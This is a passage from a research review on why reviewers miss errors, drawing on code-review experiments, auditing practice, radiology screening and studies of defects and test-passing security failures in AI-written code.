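Reviewers' attention can also be uneven for reasons unrelated to what they believe about the code. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests in popular Java projects and found that files listed later received fewer comments, even after allowing for the size of the change and whether the file was a test. Those files might have needed fewer comments, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

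The researchers asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change with five files of similar length. They seeded one error in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, they renamed these two files so that the usual alphabetical order swapped their positions. One error was a comparison that used `>` where the documentation called for `>=`, much like the error in the free-shipping example. The other was a missing `break`, which made the program continue into the next case and charge the wrong shipping cost.

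| Error | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the wrong comparison were 64% lower when its file came last. The detection rate fell by 25 percentage points, a relative drop of about 41%. The two percentages differ because odds compare the number of reviewers who found the error with the number who did not, while the detection rate compares it with the total number of reviewers. Rahman and colleagues overstate the result both by citing it as a 64% difference in likelihood and by applying it to bugs in general.

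For the missing `break`, the difference was small enough to be chance. With 106 participants, the gap between the two effects could also be chance, so the results don't establish that position matters for only one kind of error.

The first file was visible on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of participants thought a file's position had not affected whether they found the errors. Developers seem more willing to accept that file order can matter in general. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 63.9% were worried or unsure about whether the default order makes them miss bugs.

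Reviewers found the same error in the same file less often when the file was at the end of the list, so expectations based on the files' content cannot explain the difference. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines over a sequence, or that the earlier files use up the reviewer's working memory. Layout and fatigue act together in this experiment, since the order on the screen determines which file the reviewer reaches last.

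Project histories show a much weaker pattern. In the large analysis of pull requests by Rahman and colleagues, 56.7% of files in first position later turned out to have a latent bug, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and bugs is only 0.02. Their counts show slightly more bugs in later files, although at one point they describe the early, more heavily commented files as disproportionately buggy. Only pull requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so these figures partly reflect the size of the change.

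The definition of a latent bug is also crude. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a commit that touched the file and had a word such as "fix" or "error" in its message. The fix might be for a much older bug. More than half of the files were buggy by this measure, which probably reflects how programmers write commit messages as much as the quality of review.

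In the same data, after allowing for the number of files, the odds of receiving a comment were 17% higher for files that later needed a fix than for other files. A comment therefore does not mark a file as safe. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap". The gap could exist even if the comments removed many bugs, because reviewers may comment most on the files that were riskiest to begin with. If so, the result is modest evidence that reviewers' prior expectations about where to find errors are partly right.

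### Telling reviewers what to look for

A comment or an instruction can change what a reviewer expects without moving any code. Fregnan and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Spadini and colleagues showed some reviewers an earlier comment that pointed out a bug. The concern was availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because it comes easily to mind. Reviewers who had just read about one kind of bug might look for more of the same and overlook other kinds.

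The comment reminded reviewers of a kind of bug that developers do not usually look for, and it did not make them miss other kinds. This is a little surprising because, in the search model, any extra minute a reviewer spends in one place has to come from another. A reminder may instead make a fault stand out in a line that the reviewer was going to read anyway. If so, reviewers can sometimes extend their error prior while taking almost no time from the rest of the review.

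Instructions can have a similar effect. In an online experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them more likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further. Evidently, some reviewers who did not get the instruction could have found the vulnerability but were not looking for one. The instruction also gives reviewers a hint that there is something to find, but it would soon stop doing so if it came with every review.

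Both interventions depend on someone knowing which kind of error to mention. A team that has seen many security flaws can write a reminder to look for them, but it can't write one for a kind of error that none of its members has thought of.

### Starting from an AI's review

An automated review gives more specific guidance, because its comments point to particular lines. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied what this does to the human reviewer. Their 29 participants, all but one of them currently professional developers, had 11.4 years of programming experience on average. They completed 72 reviews of small programs in Java or Python, 24 under each of three conditions:

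- Without AI, the reviewer started from scratch.
- With ChatGPT, the reviewer started from comments that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-line request for a detailed review.
- With a complete review, the reviewer started from comments on every seeded issue. The researchers had written these comments and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told participants that a tool had generated them.

The researchers had seeded 48 issues across 12 versions of the programs. Most concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional defects. Participants could delete or reword the comments they received and add their own.

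| | Without AI | With ChatGPT | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the starting review (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Seeded issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average. (The average counts, 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8, give 81%, so the 89% is presumably the average of each review's percentage.) Their final reviews were longer and listed more issues than reviews written without AI, but contained no more of the seeded ones. Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The seeded issues averaged 2.2, the other issues found by people 1.8, and the other issues from ChatGPT 1.6, so the AI's review had mainly added minor points.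 It also missed serious errors, including a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the seeded issues on average, and reviewers without AI found about half. Reviewers with ChatGPT found 50%, but they would have found about 71% if they had searched as well on their own as the reviewers without AI and if their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's.

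There are two possible reasons for the shortfall. ChatGPT and the reviewers may have found the same easy issues and missed the same hard ones, so even a reviewer who searched as hard as before would have added little. Or the reviewers may have searched less outside the places ChatGPT had flagged. Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the lines that reviewers commented on support it. Each review covered about as many lines with ChatGPT as without, but the reviewers who used it tended to choose the same lines as each other, so together they covered 371 different lines instead of 484. That comparison is descriptive, and the experiment was small.

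If the effect is real, it weakens the case for a second reviewer. Two people who start from the same AI review will have much the same expectations about where the errors are, so they are more likely to both miss whatever the AI overlooked.

Participants who received the complete review kept nearly all of its comments and so reported nearly all of the seeded issues, which shows the benefit of good guidance. They saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were also no more confident than the other participants. Every comment they received was correct, so this condition can't show whether they would have rejected a false one.

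GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 42% figure should not be applied to current models. A better AI reviewer would bring results closer to those of the complete review. But the errors it still missed would be in code it hadn't flagged, where reviewers may have stopped looking. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has finished.

### A wrong expectation or a tired reviewer?

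The experiments on comments and instructions give the best evidence that reviewers' expectations about errors affect which errors they find. The researchers changed what people were looking for, kept the code the same and counted the errors found. The effect is fairly specific, in that people find more errors of a neglected kind once someone has mentioned it. The evidence that these expectations also guide where reviewers look is weaker. AI labels change how people read code, but so does a note that a fix is urgent, so the change may not come from expectations about errors. An AI review suggests what is wrong but also marks a place on the screen, so reviewers may look there only because it is marked.

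A file's position alone reduced detection of one error by 25 percentage points in a change of only five files. A missed error at the end of a long pull request may therefore have little to do with where the reviewer expected errors to be. None of these experiments asked reviewers about their expectations beforehand, so the results can't show what share of the misses came from wrong expectations. Smaller changes or a shuffled file order may help a reviewer who runs out of attention, but they will not help one who reads the faulty line while fresh and sees no reason to doubt it.

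## Records and experiments from financial auditing and medical screening

Auditors write down where they expect errors, which code reviewers rarely do. Before testing a company's accounts, they rate how likely each area is to contain a material misstatement, and they use the ratings to decide how much to test. For decades, they have also recorded the errors they find. In medical screening, researchers can count the cancers that radiologists missed, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows which patients had cancer. Auditing and code review usually have no comparable way to identify missed errors.

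### The audit risk model

Auditors base their plans on a calculation called the audit risk model:

```
audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk
```

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor approves them anyway. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error gets into the accounts, and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it. Together, these two risks make up the auditor's error prior. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss the error, which is one minus the detection rate. The auditor can only estimate inherent and control risk, but can lower detection risk by testing more. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) cites a finding that practitioners tend to set audit risk at 5%.

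Suppose an auditor is checking a large number of sales invoices, and a material misstatement would mean that 3% of them were wrong. The auditor rates inherent risk at 100%, the most cautious rating, and control risk at 50%. To keep audit risk at 5%, detection risk has to be 10%, since 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the auditor recognises every wrong invoice on sight, a random sample of 76 gives a 90% chance of including at least one. If the auditor instead rates inherent risk at 40%, detection risk can rise to 25%, and 46 invoices are enough.

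If that lower rating is wrong and inherent risk is 100%, audit risk is 12.5% instead of 5%. After finding nothing wrong in the 46 invoices, the auditor would estimate the chance of a remaining misstatement at about 6%, when it is actually 20%.

Real audits follow the model only loosely. Caster and colleagues review several studies of audit files in which the planned tests had little to do with the risks the auditors had identified. In research by Mock and Wright, more than two thirds of audits used a standard set of tests, perhaps because auditors find a standard set easier to defend. This limits the harm from rating an account's risk too low, since a low-risk account gets much the same tests as any other. But a standard set is also an error prior, which its designers fixed in advance. Caster and colleagues warn that using one may make auditors less able to add the tests they need for unusual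 errors or fraud.

### How auditors find errors

In *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors* (1982), Hylas and Ashton collected 281 errors from 152 audits and asked what had first alerted the auditor to each one. For 45.6% of the errors, the first alert came from one of three inexpensive procedures: expectations based on earlier years' audits, discussions with the client, or analytical review, which compares the figures with what past results and related accounts would suggest.

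Analytical review can expose an error that nobody had anticipated. If sales have risen by a fifth while delivery costs have stayed the same, an auditor can see that something may be wrong without having guessed what. The auditor needs an idea of what the correct figures would look like, rather than of what errors to expect.

Later studies disagree about how much these procedures contribute. Austen, Eilifsen and Messier (2003), in *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology*, asked six Norwegian firms about the largest misstatements in 58 audits of 1997 accounts. The same three procedures had found 29% of them, compared with 50% in a 1989 study by Wright and Ashton. Detailed tests, such as checking documents and reconciliations, had found 62%, and expectations from the previous year had led auditors to 7%. All the companies had at least partly computerised accounts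 by then, and auditors who didn't rely on the computer controls mostly said detailed tests were more effective or efficient. But the two studies covered different countries and firms, so computers may not explain the difference.

All of these percentages are shares of the errors that auditors found, not detection rates.

### Experiments on auditors' expectations

An auditor who notices an odd figure has to work out what caused it. Libby (1985), in *Availability and the Generation of Hypotheses in Analytical Review*, studied how auditors come up with possible explanations. Auditors tend to suggest common errors first, apparently because they come to mind more easily.

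It is usually sensible for an auditor to suspect a common error first. *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance* (Joseph, Heiman-Hoffman and Moser, 1995) examines what happens when the cause is rarer. Auditors saw a set of accounts in which sales and the amounts owed by customers were both too high, and suggested what error might be responsible. Half then received information that pointed to a very common error, recording a sale in the wrong year. The other half received information that pointed to a rarer one, recording a sale twice. Auditors who had first suggested the common error did best when it was the right answer and worst when it wasn't. Those who had first suggested something less common did moderately well in both cases.

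The search plans for the four-part code change showed the same pattern, but for a different reason. A reviewer following the wrong plan never reads the part with the error. These auditors had evidence of the rarer error but seem to have had trouble giving up their first idea. However, they chose that idea themselves, so those who began with a less common error may have differed from the others in other ways.

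Auditors can also know how common an error is and fail to use that knowledge. Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995), in *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning*, tested 47 auditors from one large firm, with an average of about three years' experience. Auditors can sort errors by the part of the business they come from, such as sales, purchases or investments, or by type of fault, such as a transaction recorded in the wrong year, one that never happened, or one with the wrong value. Experienced auditors mostly remember errors by type of fault, but firms usually organise audits by part of the business.

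Each auditor saw a series of 49 errors on a screen. Some categories of error came up four times as often as others. The auditors then planned an audit of a similar company. Some planned for one type of error at a time and divided 100 hours among the parts of the business. The others planned for one part of the business at a time and divided 100 hours among the types of error. The table shows the average hours they gave each category (the remaining hours went to other errors).

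| Times the category had come up | Planning by type of fault | Planning by part of the business |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25.3 hours | 33.3 hours |
| 14 | 31.5 hours | 27.5 hours |
| 28 | 37.4 hours | 31.0 hours |

Auditors who planned by type of fault gave more time to the parts of the business where they had seen more errors, but they gave only about 50% more hours for four times as many errors. Those who planned by part of the business, as real audits do, made no consistent use of the frequencies. The auditors could estimate how often each part of the business and each type of fault had come up, so this was not simply a failure to learn the frequencies. But they had seen them only minutes earlier, and knowledge from years of work might be easier to apply.

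Code reviewers may have a similar problem. They tend to know bugs by type, such as a missing check for an empty value, but review tools present a change file by file. A reviewer who knows that a model often leaves out such checks still has to work out which of a dozen files need one.

It is less clear how well auditors know the frequencies of real errors. Nelson and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Ashton as evidence that auditors learn them from experience. Caster and colleagues cite the same study as finding that auditors at every level of experience know them rather poorly. Both could be true, since auditors may learn only a little from the few errors they encounter. What they learn may not transfer well to other industries. In a test with seeded errors, specialists in banking or healthcare audits did well in their own industry but poorly in the other.

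### Records of detected errors

Auditors could consult records of past errors to improve their expectations, but the records contain only errors that someone found. Caster and colleagues describe the danger as a "self-fulfilling prophesy". If auditors rate an account as low-risk, they test it less and find fewer errors in it. The records then show few errors in low-risk accounts, which seems to confirm the rating.

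Suppose 4% of the invoices are wrong at each of two subsidiaries, but an auditor considers one riskier and samples 76 invoices there and 46 at the other. On average, the auditor will find about three errors at the first and fewer than two at the second. Dividing by the number of invoices checked removes this bias if both samples are random. It doesn't help with an account that nobody tested, or with errors that the test can't reveal.

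Experiments with planted errors show how misleading the records can be. Auditors often check what customers owe by writing to ask them to confirm the amount. In five studies, researchers planted errors in these amounts and counted how many the customers reported. In Caster's 1990 study, customers reported only 47%. The researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements, but customers were more likely to report errors that overstated their debt.

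In records from real audits, errors in the amounts customers owe are usually overstatements. This could be true even if understatements were equally common, because customers may be more likely to report overstatements. If they reported 60% of overstatements and 34% of understatements, for example, 64% of the errors on record would be overstatements. An auditor who didn't account for a difference in reporting might reasonably conclude that overstatements are more common and look mainly for those.

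Auditors may also fail to learn from unexpected errors. When a sample contains an error that looks unique, they often treat it as an isolated case rather than a sign of similar errors in the unsampled items. The research that Caster and colleagues review is divided on whether this is justified. Unexpected errors are particularly likely to look unique, so auditors who set them aside may keep expectations about errors that the evidence should have changed.

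The feedback problem is probably milder where auditors use the same tests whatever the risk rating, because the rating has little influence on what they find. Caster and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that auditors' risk ratings are accurate. But at least one of these, by Waller in 1993, relied on detected errors, so it can't rule out the feedback problem.

### Random samples and surprise tests

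Auditors protect against wrong expectations about where errors are mainly by sampling at random, but a small sample gives limited protection. Caster and colleagues mention evidence that auditors were using samples of only 25 to 30 items and choosing the size without statistical methods. A random sample of 30 invoices has a 60% chance of including at least one with an error if 3% of all invoices are wrong, but only a 26% chance if 1% are.

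Sampling the same accounts in the same way every year also makes it easier to hide fraud elsewhere. The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, therefore requires auditors to include some unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. The PCAOB's standard AS 2301 has a similar requirement, and its examples include unannounced visits and tests of accounts that the auditor would otherwise skip because they are small or seem low-risk.

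The IAASB (2025), which writes the international auditing standards, has revised ISA 240, effective December 15, 2026. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 240* has a corresponding revision for financial periods beginning on or after that date, so many UK companies will first encounter it in the audit of their 2027 accounts. According to a comparison by Ciferi, an auditing website, the revised international text explicitly states that auditors should vary the nature and timing of their tests, not just the sample size.

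Surprise tests of low-risk accounts can also improve the record, because they check accounts where the auditor had no particular reason to expect errors. They are less useful than random selection if auditors choose what to test, because even an auditor asked to be unpredictable will probably choose a place where they can imagine something going wrong.

### The low-prevalence effect

An error prior also includes a belief about how common errors are. People in search experiments miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which people found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 70% when 1% of them did. One explanation is that people who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and want more evidence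 before they report one.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether the effect occurs in real breast cancer screening. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms with fictitious patient details, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each added case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an added case as unusual. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

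| | Routine screening, about 1% cancers | Laboratory session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in routine screening could be seen. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Readers might miss more cancers because they have become more cautious about reporting them, or because they have become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Signal detection theory separates the two. The reader's criterion is how much evidence they want before they report a cancer, and their sensitivity, written d′, is how well they can tell the difference. The formula uses z, which converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

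```
d′ = z(share of cancers found) − z(share of healthy cases flagged)
```

A reader who only became more cautious would find fewer cancers and flag fewer healthy cases, but d′ would stay the same. The combined figures in the table give a d′ of about 1.4 in routine screening and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists seem to have been both more cautious and worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in routine screening. How much each change contributed is uncertain because the difference in healthy cases flagged was small enough to be due to chance.

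The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In routine screening, a radiologist who flags a healthy woman sends her for more tests, but a decision in the laboratory had no consequences. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists would have been at least as motivated when they thought the patients were real, but they may also have been less willing to raise a false alarm in routine screening. It would be hard to vary only the number of cancers, since radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer. The 30% miss rate is also not an estimate for screening in general, because the researchers deliberately included some cancers that earlier readers had missed.

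Finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to report another. Radiologists called this *satisfaction of search* because they thought readers were satisfied with the first finding and stopped looking too soon. In later experiments, readers who had found one lung nodule were no worse at detecting others, but their willingness to report them changed. A code reviewer who has just caught the wrong comparison in the free-shipping change might likewise stop reading, or might see the odd payment timeout and let it pass. In research that Caster and colleagues review, auditors tended instead to expand their detailed tests when analytical review pointed to a possible problem.

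### Catch trials and probe trials

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which areas they hadn't looked at. Studies of adding a second reader have had mixed results. A more promising approach is to add known targets, so that targets are no longer rare.

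In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested a replacement for the system in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the replacement, only one person reads each image first, which leaves that person time for catch trials, extra images that always contain a target. In the experiment, catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% without adding to the first readers' workload. The participants, mostly students, looked for a faint letter T in one version and a disc with fuzzy edges that represented a malignant tumour in another.

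Participants found more targets with catch trials but also raised more false alarms. When they looked for discs, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than under the two-reader system. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. The two systems also used second opinions differently, so the results do not isolate the effect of the catch trials.

Whether more false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. A false alarm in breast screening means worry and further tests for a healthy woman. A developer who wrongly suspects a line of code may lose only ten minutes, so a team might accept many false alarms to catch one serious error.

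Becker and colleagues mixed their extra targets, which they call probe trials, in with the ordinary images. In their first experiment, students looked for a T among similar-looking Ls, and 10% of the ordinary images contained one. After each probe, the screen showed where the T was. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images when there were probes, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. The results may differ from those of the disc experiment partly because a T, unlike a fuzzy disc, is easy to recognise once someone looks at it.

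In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. How much the probes helped participants find each letter depended on how often the probes contained it. When every probe contained the same letter, participants became better at finding that letter, but neither better nor significantly worse at finding the other. Similarly, code reviewers who read a comment about one kind of bug did not miss more bugs of other kinds.

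Becker and colleagues then tracked participants' eyes while 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% the other. Participants tended to look first at shapes that resembled the more common letter. They missed 12.5% of targets without looking at them when there were probes, and 17.8% when there were none. The share they looked at but failed to identify did not change significantly. This suggests that expectations about targets guide where people look, at least for simple letters, and it is better evidence than the code review experiments provide.

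Airport security uses a similar method. Software called Threat Image Projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected threats better at airports that used the system. But the system's performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how well screeners find threats that look different from the ones in the software.

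### Applying this to AI work

As AI models improve, errors in their work should become rarer, and reviewers may then miss a larger share of them. Suppose 1,000 AI-written changes contain 100 errors and reviewers miss 12%, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. If a better model makes only 10 errors in 1,000 changes but reviewers miss 30% of them, as in routine screening, the number of missed errors falls from 12 to 3, so the better model is still safer.

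Becker and colleagues point to evidence that this effect depends on how common each kind of target is, rather than how common targets are overall. Code reviewers find something to criticise far more often than radiologists find cancer, but a reviewer who finds a naming problem in every other change could still be poor at finding a security flaw that appears once a year.

Teams could seed known errors in AI-written changes to keep reviewers alert. The letter experiments suggest this would help mainly with errors that resemble the seeded ones. Becker and colleagues say a varied set of probes, such as guns, knives and bombs, might make people better at finding weapons in general, but nobody has shown this yet.

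A team's log of AI errors has the same bias as an auditor's records, so it should include how much of each kind of work the team checked. Random deep checks of AI output can reveal errors that ordinary review misses, but the results are harder to interpret than an auditor's sample. Invoices are fairly similar and an auditor can often judge one alone, whereas a line of code may be wrong only because of another line in a different file. Sampling whole changes therefore makes more sense than sampling individual lines. Even then, the team has no equivalent of a biopsy to show whether a change that passed the deep check was correct.

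The knowledge behind auditors' inherent-risk ratings may be the hardest part of auditing to transfer to AI work. Austen and colleagues found that major causes of misstatements included poorly trained staff and excessive workloads. Other studies that Caster and colleagues review found more errors in manual calculations than in automated ones. Knowing whether a company's bookkeepers were overworked does little to help an auditor judge accounts that an AI system prepared. The auditor also can't assume that the system calculates as consistently as conventional software just because both are automated. Auditors would need different warning signs for AI work, and they can't learn them from records of human mistakes.

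## Where AI-written code goes wrong, compared with human code

There are already large records of AI mistakes in software. Researchers have had language models write their own versions of hundreds of thousands of human-written functions, then compared the faults in the two sets.

### How researchers collect defects

Researchers look for defects in three main ways. They run a *static analyser*, a program that checks code without executing it and flags whatever matches one of its rules. They run tests, which compare the code's output on chosen inputs with the correct output. Or they read the code and categorise its faults by hand. Gao, Tahir and colleagues reviewed the field in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (December 2025) and have since extended the survey to 126 studies published up to June 2026. About 39% of the studies ran the code, 35% used static analysis and 28% inspected the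 code by hand.

Each method of finding defects misses some. A static analyser can check a million functions with little effort, but it finds only the kinds of fault its rules describe, and it has no information about what a function is supposed to do. Pylint, a common analyser for Python, warns about a network request with no timeout but has no rule against a timeout that is too short. It would also accept the `>` that should have been `>=` in the free-shipping example. A test could expose that error only if someone thought to try an order of exactly 50 euros. People who read the code can in principle notice anything, but they tend to look where they expect errors. A collection of defects therefore depends on what its makers looked for, as an auditor's records do.

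Analysers for different languages also have different rules, which makes their warnings hard to compare. Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which Chillarege and colleagues introduced in 1992, gets around this by sorting defects according to the change that would fix them. Six of its classes make sense for a single function:

- *Assignment*: set or use a variable correctly.
- *Algorithm*: rework the logic or the calculation.
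- *Interface*: correct how the function interacts with other code.
- *Checking*: add or repair a check on inputs, results or errors.
- *Timing/Serialization*: coordinate operations that run at the same time.
- *Function/Class/Object*: reorganise the function or the data structure it belongs to.

Someone still has to decide how to classify each rule. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), one person sorted 834 rules from three analysers and two others checked the result. Even so, an unused parameter counts as an Assignment defect in Python and as a Function/Class/Object defect in C. Only one of the Pylint rules they used concerns timing, so nearly all timing errors in Python code would not show up in the figures. Comparing human and AI code in the same language is safer than comparing code across languages, because the same rules apply to both.

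### Human and AI versions of the same functions

In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared each of 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects with versions that ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from its written description. In September 2026 the same group added 280,518 C functions, for a total of 787,562. The later study reuses the Python and Java data, so it does not independently confirm those results. The models are also old or small. "ChatGPT" is GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, which the researchers replaced for C with gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

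The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |

In each language, at least one model did better than the human programmers and at least one did worse, which averages hide. Cotroneo and colleagues report that the models averaged 22,000 more defective Java functions than people did, but DeepSeek-Coder accounts for nearly all of that difference.

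The kinds of defect differ more consistently. In Python, more than 56% of the warnings about human code are for Interface defects, while Assignment defects are the most common kind in the models' code, mostly because of unused function parameters. In Java, nearly half of the warnings about human code are for Algorithm defects, often because a function has too many branches. DeepSeek-Coder's Java has more problems with class design and checking, and it contains tens of thousands of leftover debugging messages.

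The difference in Python is less impressive than it looks. One Pylint rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings about human code. The rule flags code that uses a member of an object when the member's name starts with an underscore, which by convention marks it as private. Programmers on large projects often do this on purpose. Without that rule, Interface defects would fall to roughly a fifth of the human total. Qwen2.5-Coder also broke the rule about 106,000 times, so the rule does not distinguish human code from model code very well.

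Function length also affects the warning counts. The models' functions are about half as long as the human ones, so an analyser has less code to flag in each. Excluding the underscore rule, human Python has roughly 6 warnings per 100 lines and ChatGPT's has roughly 9, although ChatGPT's has fewer per function. Which figure is fairer depends on whether the shorter functions do everything they should. Improta and colleagues suspect that they often don't, and that the missing lines would have handled errors, unusual inputs and invalid parameters. They couldn't check this because no test suite covers nearly 800,000 functions from arbitrary projects.

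The researchers used another analyser, Semgrep, to look for security weaknesses. ChatGPT's Python had 13,419 warnings about command injection, where an attacker can insert an instruction into a command that the program runs, compared with 2,243 for human Python. But human Python had over eight times as many warnings about failing to check for unusual conditions. In C, human code had the most high-severity warnings (13,565, compared with between 5,941 and 11,491 for the models), mainly because people wrote more code that can overrun a block of memory. The models' code had more race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Qwen2.5-Coder's numbers in C are low partly because 16% of its outputs were empty or too malformed for the analysers to read.

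### Recurring kinds of bugs

In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 83% of the studies reported functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing. About 59% reported problems with reliability, speed or maintainability, and 48% reported syntax errors. These figures are shares of studies, so they do not show how common each kind of problem is. Nearly half of the studies covered Python, and 85% included a model from OpenAI's GPT family.

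Some of the bugs involve *hallucination*, in which a model makes something up. In code, this often means calling a function or using a library that does not exist. Here is an invented example:

```
from datetime import date

def days_left(deadline):
    return date.today().days_until(deadline)
```

Python's date objects have no `days_until` method. The name is plausible enough that a reviewer might not question it, but a function that calls the method fails the first time anyone runs it.

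A missing corner case is harder to catch. GPT-3.5 wrote a longer version of the following function, which should return `True` if all the keys in a dictionary are lower-case strings or all are upper-case strings, and `False` otherwise:

```
def check_dict_case(d):
    if len(d) == 0:
        return False
    keys = list(d.keys())
    if keys[0].islower():
        return all(key.islower() for key in keys)
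    return all(key.isupper() for key in keys)
```

The code handles an empty dictionary but not a key that is a number. Given the keys `"a"` and `8`, it crashes instead of returning `False`. A test that used only string keys would pass.

The last example leaves out a safeguard. It is supposed to let users read files from one folder:

```
import os

def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.join("/srv/reports", name)
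    return open(path).read()
```

The code works for every ordinary file name. But a user who asks for `../../etc/passwd` gets a system file from outside the folder, because the code doesn't check where the finished path leads.

Of these three bugs, the hallucinated method is the least like a human mistake and probably the least dangerous, since almost any test would reveal it. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers that is consistent with this. Respondents found syntax errors easiest to fix and had trouble diagnosing bugs such as misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which resemble the mistakes developers make.

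### Failures that pass the tests

The file-reading function is a plausible-but-wrong patch, a code change that passes the available tests but fails stronger ones or breaks a requirement. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied such patches, which they call silent failures, in security work. They gave 150 tasks to seven systems of AI agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own. Some tasks were to rewrite insecure code securely, and others were to repair a real vulnerability. This produced 1,030 usable traces, each a record of one system's attempt at one task.

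Bai and colleagues first checked that each patch was valid code and passed the available functional checks. They then ran a security analyser and calculated a risk score, which rises when, for example, a patch contains both input from a user and a dangerous operation. These two checks flagged 252 patches that had passed the first stage. The researchers read all of them and confirmed 170 as silent failures:

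| | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the agent left out a protection that the task required | 82 | 48.2% |
| Introduction: the agent added a new vulnerability | 52 | 30.6% |
| Inadequacy: the agent added a protection that an attacker can get around | 36 | 21.2% |

All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, and the researchers chose many of the tasks because they expected them to reveal new kinds of failure. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents fail silently, though the categories of failure are more likely to still apply.

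The true share of omissions may be higher than 48.2%. Both automatic checks mainly search for dangerous code that is present, so a patch that didn't check a user's permissions, but contained nothing else suspicious, would probably not have been among the 252.

### Why omissions are hard to see

A review tool shows the lines that a patch adds or deletes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. In 42 of the 82 omissions, the agent kept a dangerous operation that was already in the code. It often made small changes nearby, such as renaming variables or limiting the length of an input. The reviewer of such a patch sees those changes, but the dangerous operation appears only as an unchanged line or not at all.

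In another 22 cases, the patch left out a protection that the task required but nothing in the existing code suggested. No line in these patches is wrong, so reading each one more carefully would not help much. The reviewer has to know what the change should contain and notice that it is missing. Writing a short list of requirements before opening the change might help.

Unused parameters are an exception, because a tool can detect this kind of omission. If `read_report` accepted a list of permitted folders but never used it, Pylint would flag the unused parameter. The thousands of unused parameters in the models' code may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than their low severity suggests.

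Inadequate protections can mislead reviewers. One agent in the experiment tried to keep users inside a folder by comparing paths as plain text, but a check that a path starts with `/srv/reports` also accepts `/srv/reports-private`. A reviewer looking for a path check would find one and might well move on, which is a decision error. Inadequate protections had the highest average risk score of the three categories, though the score is only a rough estimate.

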